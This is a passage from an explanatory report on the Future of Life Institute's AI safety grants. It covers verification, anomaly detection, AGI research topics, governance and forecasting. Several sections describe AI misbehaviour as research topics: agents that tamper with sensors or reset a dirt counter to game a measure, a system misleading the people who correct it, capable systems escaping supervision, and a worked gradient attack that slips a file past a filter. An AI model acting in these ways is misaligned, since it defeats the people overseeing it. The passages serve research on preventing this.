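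The Future of Life Institute lists four papers from the project, all from 2016, and two of them concern a shortcut for counting. Suppose a model describes a street with 20 yes-or-no facts, which have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If all are equally likely and the pedestrian steps out in 131,072 of them, the probability is one in eight. A computer could check each of those combinations, but 200 facts would produce far too many to check.

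Instead, the program adds random parity rules to the combinations in which the pedestrian steps out. A rule might require that an even number of the facts 3, 8, 11 and 16 be true. Each rule removes about half of the combinations, and the program uses a solver to check only whether any are left. If none are left after about 17 rules, there were roughly 2¹⁷ (131,072) to begin with. This estimate is rough, but repeating the process with new rules can make a large error as unlikely as the user wants.

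*Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting*, one of the four papers, is about how many facts each rule has to mention. Short rules are easier for the solver but less reliable at cutting the set in half. The mathematics is useful to anyone who counts this way.

The certificate covers only the calculation, so if the model is wrong about how pedestrians behave, the car can get a certified answer that is wrong for real pedestrians. The method also needs a model whose uncertain facts someone has listed. A large language model has no such list, and it calculates the probability of the next word directly from billions of learned numbers.

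### Measuring errors without an answer key

Liang received $255,160 to study what happens when a system's assumptions fail. He complained in his proposal that most systems "happily continue to predict and act" on inputs far outside their scope. He planned to train models that could handle a range of conditions, and to have them detect failures while running and switch to a safe fallback.

FLI credits the project with two papers. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation with only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), by Liang and Jacob Steinhardt, presents a way to estimate how often a model is wrong on new data without knowing the right answers. Steinhardt also helped to organise a workshop on reliable machine learning that year.

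Suppose a car in an unfamiliar city uses a camera, a radar and a laser scanner to judge whether the road is clear. Each sensor is right more than half the time, is equally reliable on clear and blocked roads, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. Nobody has checked whether the sensors are right, but the car can record how often they agree.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
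| Camera and radar | 74% | 0.48 |
| Camera and laser | 66% | 0.32 |
| Radar and laser | 62% | 0.24 |

A sensor's edge is 2a − 1, where a is its accuracy. If the sensors make mistakes independently, each entry in the last column is the product of the two sensors' edges. The square of the camera's edge is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its edge is 0.8, so it is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the radar and 70% for the laser.

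The method's weakness is that it assumes the sensors make errors independently. If fog blinds the camera and the laser together, they will agree because they are making the same mistake, and the car will overestimate the accuracy of both. Fog is the kind of new condition the method is supposed to help with. The method is better than assuming that the new city is just like the old one, but the engineer still has to know which assumption holds in both.

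The second paper, *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision* (2016), describes a system that answers only when every rule that fits its training data gives the same answer. Its answers are certain to be right if the correct rule is among those it considers. The same condition limits CIRL. A large neural network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways that give different answers on new cases, so a network that required unanimity would rarely answer.

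Two smaller grants addressed the same problem. Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago received $134,247 to work on prediction methods that assume the worst case consistent with past data, which makes a system less confident when conditions change. FLI lists two 2016 papers from his project. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech received $121,642 to estimate when deep neural networks are wrong. His subject was the closest of all to later AI systems, but FLI lists no paper from his project.

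### Unknown unknowns

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State received $200,000 to begin work on "unknown unknowns", things that a system's designers had not anticipated. In a short history published by the Future of Life Institute, he explained that early AI dealt with "known knowns", such as chess, where the program has complete information. From the 1980s, researchers used probability to handle "known unknowns".

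FLI's list includes one paper from the project, on how much data a program needs to spot rare patterns. The clearest result, in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), came too late for the list. Dietterich and his four co-authors thanked FLI, the technology company Huawei and the NSF. Their example is a program that identifies insects in freshwater samples for environmental monitoring. It assigns any insect from a new species to one of the species it has learned, which leads to false conclusions. The researchers wanted it to raise an alarm for, say, 95% of the insects from new species.

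The method needs two sets of data, one containing only known species and one unlabelled mixture in which a known share α is new. An anomaly detector gives every insect a score, with higher scores for stranger ones. The program then has to choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Nobody has labelled the new insects, so it cannot simply count how many of them fall below a given threshold, but it can work this out by subtraction:

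F_new = (F_mixed − (1 − α)F_known) / α

Each F is the fraction of a group that scores at or below the threshold. Suppose α is 0.1, F_mixed is 0.86 and F_known is 0.95. Then F_new = (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1 = 0.05, so the program catches 95% of the new insects. In a mixture of 1,000 insects, the counts are as follows.

| | No alarm | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known species | 855 | 45 | 900 |
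| New species | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| All | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

About a third of the alarms are false. Even a poor detector can catch 95% of the new insects if the threshold is low enough, so the guarantee does not depend on the detector's quality. A better detector would raise fewer false alarms, which would leave a scientist fewer insects to check.

Dividing by α makes the method sensitive to small errors. If the program measured F_mixed as 0.87 instead of 0.86, its estimate of F_new would rise from 5% to 15%. If only 1% of insects were new, the same error would shift the estimate ten times as far. Liu and his co-authors proved how much data is enough to be 95% sure of catching at least 90% of new insects when the threshold is set to miss an estimated 5%. Their formula gives about 315,000 insects in each set when α is 10%, and about 35 million when α is 1%.

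In practice, far fewer examples were enough. Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight standard datasets of 568 to 13,624 examples each, hiding some categories during training. On five of the eight, it caught very close to 95% of the hidden categories. False alarms were a bigger problem, ranging from 3.6% to 26.9% of known items on the six datasets that were not image collections, and higher for images. If α is overestimated, the program still catches enough new items, but an overestimate of one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by as much as 34 points.

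Liu and his co-authors believed this guarantee was the first of its kind under similarly general conditions, but it covers only some unknown unknowns. The new species must already appear in the unlabelled sample, the user must have a fair idea of how common they are, and any that appear later must resemble those already there. Liu and his co-authors say the guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose what to send.

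That last limit matters most for large models. The formula works with any anomaly score, including one from a neural network, so a developer could calculate a threshold for a chatbot's inputs. But the guarantee would not hold, because people constantly ask chatbots new things and some try to fool them.

### Robots that describe their journeys

Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 for work on robots that explain their actions, a topic that had no heading in the research priorities document. Her team worked with CoBots, wheeled robots that run errands in office buildings. Someone who meets one in a corridor can't tell where it has been or why it is late.

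FLI lists two papers from the project. *Verbalization* (2016) is about turning the record of a robot's journey into words. *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization* (2016) is about adjusting the description to suit the listener. For example, a visitor might only want to hear that the robot came from the third floor, while an engineer might want to hear that it waited 40 seconds at a blocked door.

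These descriptions are trustworthy because the robot plans its route on a map and keeps a log. The text is based on the log, and an engineer can check it against the log. Explaining a choice is harder than describing a route, but a robot that plans explicitly at least has a record of the alternatives it considered.

A large language model keeps no such record. It can write a fluent account of its reasons, but the same network generates that account, which may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Veloso's method therefore doesn't transfer to it, and systems without a readable log turned out to be the difficult case. Her choice of subject was still well timed, since DARPA soon started a programme on explainable AI.

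### One grant for security

Judging by the project summaries, only one of the 37 grants is directly about security. Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne received $98,532, or 1.5% of the money, to test how easily attackers can fool machine learning systems.

Rubinstein treated an attack as a calculation. Suppose a filter gives each file a score of 3a + b, where a and b measure two suspicious features, and blocks any file that scores above 10. A malicious file with a = 3 and b = 2 scores 11. The gradient shows that changing a affects the score three times as much as changing b, so the attacker reduces a by 0.5, which lowers the score to 9.5 and gets the file through. Real systems have thousands of inputs, but a computer can calculate their gradients automatically. Rubinstein also planned to study poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

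Benjamin Rubinstein's project was meant mainly to produce software that any company or agency could run against its own system. In *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (2016), FLI's Revathi Kumar described a demonstration in which his group altered a photograph of a face until a recognition program identified it as a very different one. Rubinstein compared the work to walking around a castle looking for holes in the walls. He worried that existing tools were too theoretical for the people who guard such systems.

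The grant ran until 2018, and the University of Melbourne links two publications to it. One, from 2016, is about strategic games and attacks on machine learning. The other, *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2018), examines whether attacks of the kind he had proposed are good enough. This matters because a failed attack may mean either that the system is secure or that the attack was weak.

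Researchers still use gradients to look for inputs that fool large models, but the idea did not come from this grant. Li's proposal for the same round already mentioned studies in which invisible changes to an image made neural networks fail. Rubinstein was not new to the field either. *Dr Benjamin Rubinstein*, a profile by the Australian science organisation AIPS, calls him internationally recognised in it.

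A few other grants dealt with topics close to security. Adrian Weller's $50,000 project at Cambridge considered AI agents that would police other agents, perhaps by setting traps for them. FLI's list also includes two papers on differential privacy, which limits what published results reveal about any one person. The research priorities document had recommended building "containers" for untrustworthy AI systems, but none of the project summaries included a plan to build them.

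## Why did the 2018 round turn to general AI, and what did it fund?

FLI opened its second round on 20 December 2017. This time it wanted only research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could outdo people at every cognitive task.

The Future of Life Institute focused its 2018 round on artificial general intelligence (AGI) because relatively little money went to the problems that would become crucial if researchers built it, according to its call for proposals, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017). AI safety had gained institutions, research groups and potential funders since 2015, but many of them worked on immediate problems or on the effects of using existing kinds of machine learning more widely. Proposals therefore had to concern AGI directly or explain how the work was a "necessary stepping stone" towards making AGI safe and beneficial.

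This is a sensible argument for a small funder, since $2 million makes more difference in a subject that few others fund. But FLI gave no figures to show how lopsided the field was. Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, gave a similar reason for the theme of FLI's next conference: many groups were now working on AI's near future, so FLI wanted to look further ahead.

### What changed in the call

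| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to much more advanced AI | An advantage | A requirement |
| Meaning of "robust" | Benefits "are guaranteed" | Benefits "have some guarantees" |
| Expected split | 50% computer science, 50% other subjects | 70% computer science and related fields, 30% other subjects |
| Project grants | $100,000 to $500,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Centre grants | $500,000 to $1.5 million | None |
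| Suggested topics | FLI's research priorities and survey | Those texts, a newer survey and 17 requested topics |

FLI did not say why it weakened "guaranteed", but the new wording is more accurate because a proof guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions are true.

Most of the procedure stayed the same, including the two stages, the confidential review and the 15% cap on overhead. FLI also repeated its refusal to fund researchers who were "fishing for money", in the same words as in 2015. The warning mattered more in 2018 because someone who worked on robots or game theory had to claim a connection to AGI to apply.

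### Seventeen requested topics

FLI asked technical safety researchers for suggestions and compiled a list from their answers, *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017). Many of the topics came from two research agendas. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was about accidents that machine-learning systems might cause, and MIRI's *Agent Foundations* was about the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making. Applicants could propose other topics, but FLI gave the listed ones special consideration.

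Several topics dealt with badly specified goals. A robot whose only goal is to carry a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room contains many other things it could damage. FLI wanted a general measure of side effects that would not require a separate penalty for each one. It also wanted agents whose goals referred to the actual state of the world, because an agent whose goals refer only to its sensor readings can gain by tampering with the sensors.

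Another topic was Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Future of Life Institute listed four ways this can happen and asked whether there were more:

- The measure contains errors, and choosing the highest score selects for lucky errors. If true quality and error vary equally and independently, in the usual bell-shaped way, an option that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better.
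- The measure goes along with the goal without causing it. Tidy homes may contain more fresh flowers, but a cleaning robot that buys flowers does not make a home tidier.
- The link breaks down at extremes. Collecting more dirt means a cleaner floor only until the floor is clean.
- Someone who knows about the measure exploits it, for example by resetting the robot's dirt counter before the owner checks it.

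In one of its more speculative questions, on corrigibility, FLI asked whether there is a "basin of attraction", a range of imperfect starting points from which corrections reliably lead to acceptable goals. For example, each correction might halve the error in a system's goals, so that an error of 8 falls to 4, then 2, then 1. A system with a larger error might instead mislead the people correcting it, and its error could grow. If there is such a basin, designers do not have to get the goals exactly right at the start.

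Other topics included interpretability (working out what a model is doing internally) and agents that create successors with different values. Only one topic, modelling races between organisations or nations, was mainly about policy, although FLI expected to spend about 30% of the money outside technical fields.

### The research landscape

The call also referred applicants to *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a survey that Richard Mallah wrote for the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. FLI turned it into an interactive map linking related topics, the *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*.

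Mallah kept the headings verification, validity (which he called validation), security and control from the 2015 priorities document, and added a fifth, foundations, for subjects such as decision theory and machines that modify themselves. The survey spends about 20 pages on validation, which means choosing the right requirements, and about three on verification, which means proving that a system meets them. This suggests that Mallah found much more to study in validation.

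The new survey also filled some gaps in the 2015 scheme. It added transparency and interpretability to the control category, and misuse to the security category. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and unsupervised risk estimation, both subjects of papers from the first round, were now separate topics. This is modest evidence that the first grants influenced what FLI asked for next, though the survey was FLI's own.

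### 181 applications and ten awards

According to its annual report for 2018, the Future of Life Institute received applications from 181 teams, which requested $47 million in total, or about $260,000 each. It funded ten of them, or one in 18, compared with one in eight in 2015. The winners received about 4% of the money requested.

Conn announced the awards, which total $2,000,036, on 25 July 2018. The two largest were $276,000 each, well below the $400,000 at the top of the range. That is exactly $240,000 plus 15% overhead, which suggests budgets of $80,000 a year for three years.

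| Principal investigator | Question | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe, Yale | What do people need to know to govern advanced AI? | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | How could people control an ideally intelligent agent? | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | How can a machine learn from people who want different things? | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Can people oversee a more capable machine by splitting up hard tasks? | $225,000 |
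| The Anh Han, Teesside | Which incentives would keep competitors in an AI race safe? | $224,747 |
| José Hernández-Orallo, Cambridge | What makes AI general, and how does generality affect risk? | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone, Texas | Can people teach morality to the machines they work with? | $200,000 |
| Joshua Tenenbaum, MIT | How do people cooperate without planning in advance? | $150,000 |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | How can a machine infer goals when several people affect each other? | $100,000 |
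| James Miller, Smith College | What might an AGI's utility function look like? | $78,289 |

All the projects except those of Dafoe, Han and Miller were technical. These seven technical projects received $1,421,000, or 71% of the money, almost exactly the share FLI had predicted. No award went to education or outreach.

At least $2 million of Musk's $10 million remained after the two rounds. If all of Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 went to the 2015 awards, Musk paid only about $5.5 million toward them, and about $2.5 million remained.

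Neither Conn's announcement nor the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* accounts for the remainder. Some of it may have gone to extending first-round projects, since FLI had told grantees that it might offer some of them more money. FLI was still supporting research from that round in 2018, according to the annual report, but those payments may just have been the final instalments of the original grants.

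For the 2015 round, FLI published a long list of papers by its grantees. FLI's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* marks the 2018 round as completed and gives an abstract of each project. The abstracts describe what the researchers planned, so they are good evidence of what FLI chose to fund but don't show whether the research succeeded.

### Overseeing a more capable machine

Evans wanted a way of building AGI that was "safely scalable", meaning that the system would become better aligned with human interests as its machine-learning components improved. He argued that with existing methods, alignment might get worse as those components improved. A person can correct a system only while she understands what it is doing, and a system with greater mental resources than hers may escape her supervision.

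His project was about iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for overseeing work that is too complicated for a person to judge alone. Christiano had raised this problem in his own 2015 project. In the amplification step, a person works on a task with help from several copies of an AI assistant. The group is slow but more capable than the person or one assistant alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant to do quickly what the group did slowly. The person then works with copies of the new assistant, and the process repeats.

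Suppose the first assistant can do what a person does in one hour, and a person spends an hour on a task with help from ten copies of it. Together they do 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 hours' worth of work. If a new assistant is trained to match the group and keeps all of that ability, a person with ten copies of it does 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 hours' worth, and the next group does 1,111. The overseer is always a person with ten assistants, so she should stay ahead of any one of them.

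The arithmetic holds only if hard tasks divide neatly into small ones and errors do not spread. If each of the 111 hour-long pieces has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, and any mistake ruins the answer, the answer is right only about a third of the time. A real scheme would need people or assistants to check each other's work.

Evans could not test the full proposal because the machines were not good enough, so he planned to use people in place of the AI assistants. The question, which he called "factored cognition", was whether people can do sophisticated reasoning by dividing it into many small, mostly independent tasks. If 300 people each read one page of a novel and then tried to work out together whether the narrator was lying, they could easily find every mention of a character, but they might miss a change of tone that someone reading the whole book would notice.

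If people failed at such tasks, it would cast serious doubt on Christiano's proposal. Even if they succeeded, the proposal would still depend on distillation, and experiments with human stand-ins cannot show whether that step would work. A machine trained to copy a careful group might learn to give the same answers without learning to be as careful.

### An ideal agent

Hutter had spent a decade developing Universal AI, a mathematical theory of an agent that acts as intelligently as possible in any environment. The agent considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed. It gives each program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

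Suppose only two programs fit the observations, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter gets 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If an action would earn 10 under the shorter program and lose 100 under the longer, its expected value is (80 − 100)/9, or about −2.2. The agent therefore doesn't take the action, even though it would probably have earned 10.

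Nobody can build this agent, because no computer can check every possible program. The theory is useful for safety because it can show which kinds of misbehavior more intelligence would not fix. When an ordinary system misbehaves, its designers can hope that a more intelligent version would do better, but no version could be more intelligent than the ideal agent.

The Future of Life Institute's abstract lists four gaps in the theory. First, the agent cannot model itself reliably. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate the agent, so none of these environments can contain an exact copy of it. Second, the theory covers only a single agent. Third, the agent does not explore safely, even though some experiments are fatal. Fourth, nobody understood well how to give the agent goals that match human values.

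Two months before the award, Hutter and two colleagues completed *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which lists the AGI safety problems researchers had identified and surveys recent work on solving them. His project is the clearest example of research that probably only a funder interested in AGI would want. It is difficult to apply because a theorem about an agent with unlimited computing power may not hold for one that has to take shortcuts.

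### Learning from more than one person

Four projects were about machines that deal with several people or with other machines. Most of the 2015 work on preferences had assumed one person and one robot.

Sadigh's project started from the fact that people have different preferences. Suppose 60% of a self-driving car's passengers firmly prefer a slow ride and 40% a fast one. A program that assumes everyone has the same preferences would infer from the 60–40 split that passengers hardly care about speed. Asking each passenger twice could reveal the mistake. If passengers really chose at random with those odds, only 52% would give the same answer both times (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), whereas nearly everyone would if the two groups had firm preferences.

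She planned to learn such a mixture of preferences by asking people to compare options, with the program choosing informative comparisons. She also planned to study what happens when people act in ways that none of the learned preferences explain. This second part is closer to the problem that limits CIRL, which is that the true goal may not be among those the robot considers.

Ermon, who had worked on certificates for probabilities in the first round, turned to inferring people's goals from how they behave in groups. Suppose two drivers, Ann and Ben, meet at a one-lane bridge. Each would rather cross first than wait, but would much rather wait than collide. Ben always drives on, so Ann waits. A program that ignored Ben would infer that Ann likes waiting, and a robot that copied her might wait at an empty bridge. Ermon wanted methods that explain each person's behaviour as a response to everyone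 else's, including when people behave irrationally. Even then, the same behaviour can fit several sets of goals, and adding people usually increases the number of sets that fit.

Stone worked on "ad hoc teamwork", in which machines have to cooperate without having agreed on a plan. For example, rescue robots from different manufacturers might meet for the first time at a collapsed building. According to his abstract, research on such teams had ignored morality. He proposed to extend TAMER, a method in which a machine learns from a person's approval or disapproval of its actions. In the new version, M-TAMER, human teammates would give negative feedback when a machine did something morally bad, and the machine would gradually develop an "inner-conscience".

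Teammates can object only to what they notice, so a machine could learn to avoid only the wrongs they see. They may also disagree about what is wrong, and the abstract doesn't specify whose feedback would count.

Tenenbaum planned to study how people manage this kind of teamwork and to build computer models of it. Suppose a robot and a woman are making a meal, and the robot considers her equally likely to start with the salad or the soup. She walks to the fridge, which she would do 90% of the time for the salad and 30% of the time for the soup. The robot now gives the salad a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, so it starts on the soup. People constantly make such inferences about their partners, who are also making inferences about them. The abstract for his project, "Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation", discusses coordination but not fairness.

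### What "general" means

Hernández-Orallo questioned the idea behind FLI's round. FLI's definition of AGI combines how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them, but these two properties can vary independently. Suppose one system can solve problems up to difficulty 3 in ten subjects, and another up to difficulty 10 in three subjects. Each has a total score of 30, but the first is more general and the second is more capable within its range.

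He asked which of these would be safer, and whether researchers could make AI more powerful by gradually broadening it instead of letting its performance grow explosively. He planned to compare many approaches to AI, including some that were out of fashion. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* similarly examines how design choices in less-explored kinds of AI affect safety, though nothing on FLI's page connects it to the grant. The question matters in practice because a regulator who wants to restrict AGI needs to know what to measure.

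Miller, an economist, proposed a guide to utility functions for people who theorise about AGI. Economists usually assume that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the last, but to an AGI it might be worth more. If an AGI's utility were the square of its wealth, it would prefer a 50% chance of $100 (an expected utility of 5,000) to a certain $60 (a utility of 3,600), and it would keep gambling. Miller also planned to consider whether the utility functions of alien superintelligences might explain why nobody has seen them.

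### What the focus gained and excluded

The restriction to AGI let FLI support work that conventional agencies would probably have rejected, such as Hutter's study of an agent nobody can build. It also brought in new people. Eight of the ten principal investigators had not led a first-round project.

But the panel seems to have applied the rule loosely. The abstracts by Ermon, Sadigh, Stone and Tenenbaum do not mention AGI, and their grants totalled $700,000, 35% of the money. The four presumably made the connection in their full proposals, and Sadigh spoke of AGIs when she won her grant. Still, all four projects would fit just as well in a programme on household robots or self-driving cars, and nobody could have shown in 2018 that any of them was a *necessary* step towards safe AGI.

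Other subjects fared worse under the rule. None of the 2018 awards was mainly about autonomous weapons, legal liability, jobs or attacks on machine-learning systems, all of which FLI had funded research on in 2015. None was mainly about interpretability either, although FLI had asked for proposals on it. FLI does not publish rejected proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel turned down good projects on these subjects or never received any.

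The main weakness is FLI's distinction between AGI and short-term issues that arose from extrapolating present machine learning. The most general AI systems of 2026, large language models, came from that kind of extrapolation, as companies trained bigger neural networks on more data. Much of the work that FLI left to others in 2018 therefore turned out to concern the leading candidates for AGI. Evans's project suits these models well, because a person can divide a written question among many copies of a model. Few people foresaw in 2018 that bigger networks and more data would produce such general systems. An applicant who did would have struggled to test the idea with an FLI grant, which could pay for some cloud computing but not for large computing facilities.

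## What came of the governance and forecasting grants?

FLI also paid people to study how governments and companies should handle AI, and when very capable machines might arrive. In 2015 it made ten grants totaling $2,449,140 for work on policy, law, ethics and economics. In 2018 it gave another $500,747 to two projects on governing AGI and on races to build it.

### The Oxford–Cambridge centre

The largest award in either round, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom's Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and made up more than a fifth of the 2015 money. FHI at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge shared the award. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) predicted that the money would make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human machines. In the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research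 into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI described a planned team of computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts.

In his proposal, Bostrom noted that governments had often made policy for dangerous technologies, such as nuclear fission, only after the technologies were in use. His centre would "formulate, analyze, and test" policies for superhuman AI before anyone built it.

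Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, listed three publications, all from April 2016. The most relevant to policy was Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, on whether developers should share their work. He thought sharing was mostly good in the short term, but that shared code and science could later narrow the gap between competitors, so that any developer who paused for safety would lose the lead. He did not see this drawback in sharing safety methods.

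The second was a draft by Toby Ord on what people might learn about AI from the development of the atomic bomb, including how to keep secrets and how rivals behave in a race. The third was Orseau and Armstrong's technical paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*.

The centre's staff also worked on topics not closely related to AI policy. Three spent several weeks on technology forecasting, especially the future of blockchains, and another was writing a paper on decision theory with researchers at MIRI. Two workshops in Oxford were closer to the plan. The Future of Life Institute reports that participants at one of them looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda and discussed with Open Philanthropy what major funders might support.

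The centre had not delivered tested policies by 2018. In a part of Kumar's profile that dates from that year, Jade Leung, a researcher in the programme that grew out of the centre, said they did not have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". The subject was young, but this was well short of what the proposal had promised.

In December 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced a ten-year Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, funded by a grant of just over $15 million, ten times FLI's. Bostrom and Stuart Russell would lead branches at Oxford and Berkeley. CSER had developed the proposal, and the new centre planned to work closely with Bostrom's centre, but nothing in the announcement suggests that FLI's grant led to the new centre.

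### From the centre to GovAI

The centre's most durable result was a research group on the global politics of AI. By September 2016, Carrick Flynn was helping Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, to set it up. By 2018, Dafoe and Bostrom were co-directing FHI's Governance of AI Program, which Kumar described as the main research programme to evolve from the centre.

Dafoe won $276,000 in FLI's 2018 round. His abstract, published by the Future of Life Institute, set out four lines of research:

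- Chinese AI research and thinking about policy
- relations between governments and AI companies
- ways to verify agreements on how countries develop and use AI
- properties of AI systems that might affect how states govern them

The third is a familiar problem from arms control. Two countries might both want to limit a dangerous kind of AI, but neither will sign an agreement that the other could break in secret. Inspectors can look for missile silos, but a data centre training a forbidden system looks much like one doing permitted work.

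Dafoe also published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in August 2018. It divided the subject into the technical landscape (what AI could become able to do), AI politics (how companies and states would pursue their interests) and AI governance (which institutions and values people should want). The agenda became a standard introduction to the field. But FLI had announced the grant only a month earlier, so it can hardly have paid for much of the work.

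The programme had also published a report on China's AI strategy, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, that March. FLI was therefore helping an existing group continue its research. If the grants had a large effect on this group, it was probably through the 2015 award, which supported the centre before the group existed.

In 2021 the group left Oxford and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Dafoe moved to DeepMind. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped FHI from hiring and raising money in 2020, and it closed the institute on 16 April 2024. The closure left the centre FLI had funded without a home at Oxford, but its main successor, GovAI, was already independent, which was important for its survival.

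### Asking researchers for dates

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's forecasting project, received $49,310. Grace proposed to estimate when computers would match the brain's processing power, and to look for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies as a guide to whether AI might make one. She wrote in 2015 that the grant and a smaller one from FHI meant the project was "no longer in urgent need of support".

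Grace's best-known work was a 2016 survey she ran with John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans of everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. They contacted 1,634 researchers and 352 replied, a response rate of about 21%. They reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

The survey's main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061. Another question, about occupations, was when it would be possible to build machines that did any job better and more cheaply than people. Those answers gave an even chance within 122 years, or by 2138.

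Changing the wording moved the date by 77 years. These answers are hard to reconcile, since machines that can do every task in a job can do the job. Perhaps people imagine a narrow exercise when they read "task" and all the work of a surgeon or teacher when they read "occupation".

A smaller change in the question also affected the forecasts. When researchers were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, their answers implied earlier dates than when they were asked for the chance for a fixed year. The result is therefore better evidence of how uncertain researchers were than of when the machines will arrive. It also leaves out the four in five who did not reply, who may have found the subject less interesting.

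FLI probably paid for part of this survey, which took place in 2016, because its grant supported a part-time researcher at AI Impacts until September of that year. But neither Grace's announcement nor FLI's project summary mentions a survey, and FLI's list of grantee papers does not include the article. FLI deserves some credit for keeping AI Impacts going, but not for commissioning the survey.

Grace and her colleagues repeated the main questions in 2022 and 2023. They compared the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

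| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast for tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The release of much more capable chatbots between the last two surveys may well explain the change, although the comparison is imperfect because the 2023 survey covered more conferences. The trend is still more informative than any of the dates, since an oddly worded question should affect every survey in roughly the same way.

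The first survey also found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. In his 2018 abstract, Dafoe used this result to argue that people should start designing institutions to govern AGI. A small forecasting grant had thus supported a survey that helped make the case for a larger governance grant. But Dafoe co-wrote the survey, so his use of it does not show that outsiders found it persuasive.

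### Control of weapons

Heather Roff received $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations had started using the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. The British campaign group Article 36, which had coined the phrase, became Roff's partner on the project.

Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* for a UN meeting in April that year. They started from two premises. First, people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. Second, someone who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

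The second premise is more useful because it rules out an easy way to comply. Suppose a system shows an officer 60 targets an hour and she has to approve each one. If checking a target properly takes five minutes, she can either check 12 an hour and miss the rest, or approve all 60 without checking them properly. A human is in the loop in both cases, but she exercises judgement only in the first.

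According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, Roff and Moyes said that control depends on predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and enough time for a person to step in. Roff also argued that commanders could not pass their moral duties to a machine. In each attack, a commander must take precautions and judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate.

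Her second result was a database of 284 weapons systems from the five largest arms exporters: Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. She recorded which of about 20 abilities, such as navigation or target identification, each weapon had. She then grouped the abilities into scores for self-mobility (moving without help), self-direction (finding targets) and self-determination (planning and setting goals). Most "smart" weapons scored highly on the first two, but few, if any, had self-determination.

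This was useful because the UN discussions had usually mentioned only two or three existing weapons as possible examples of autonomy. It also showed why autonomy is difficult to define in yes-or-no terms. The US Department of Defense called a weapon autonomous if it could "select and engage" targets without further human action, but Roff pointed out that nobody had clarified how selecting a target differed from detecting one.

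Later that year, according to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control*, Roff argued that the laws of war seriously limit autonomous weapons if commanders have to make these judgements themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the international debate. Article 36 had begun that work before the grant, so FLI helped define an idea that was already spreading. FLI's list of grantee papers omits the briefing for the UN, even though the briefing acknowledges FLI's money. This is another reason not to treat the list as complete.

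### Liability, taxes and trading

Peter Asaro received $116,974 to study who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. Suppose a shopping program buys a dangerous chemical because it misinterpreted a request. The program caused the purchase, but nobody can sue or punish it. Its owner did not ask for the chemical, and its maker may have had no way to foresee the mistake. Asaro wanted to distinguish causing an event from being legally or morally responsible for it, because in law all three usually apply to the same person.

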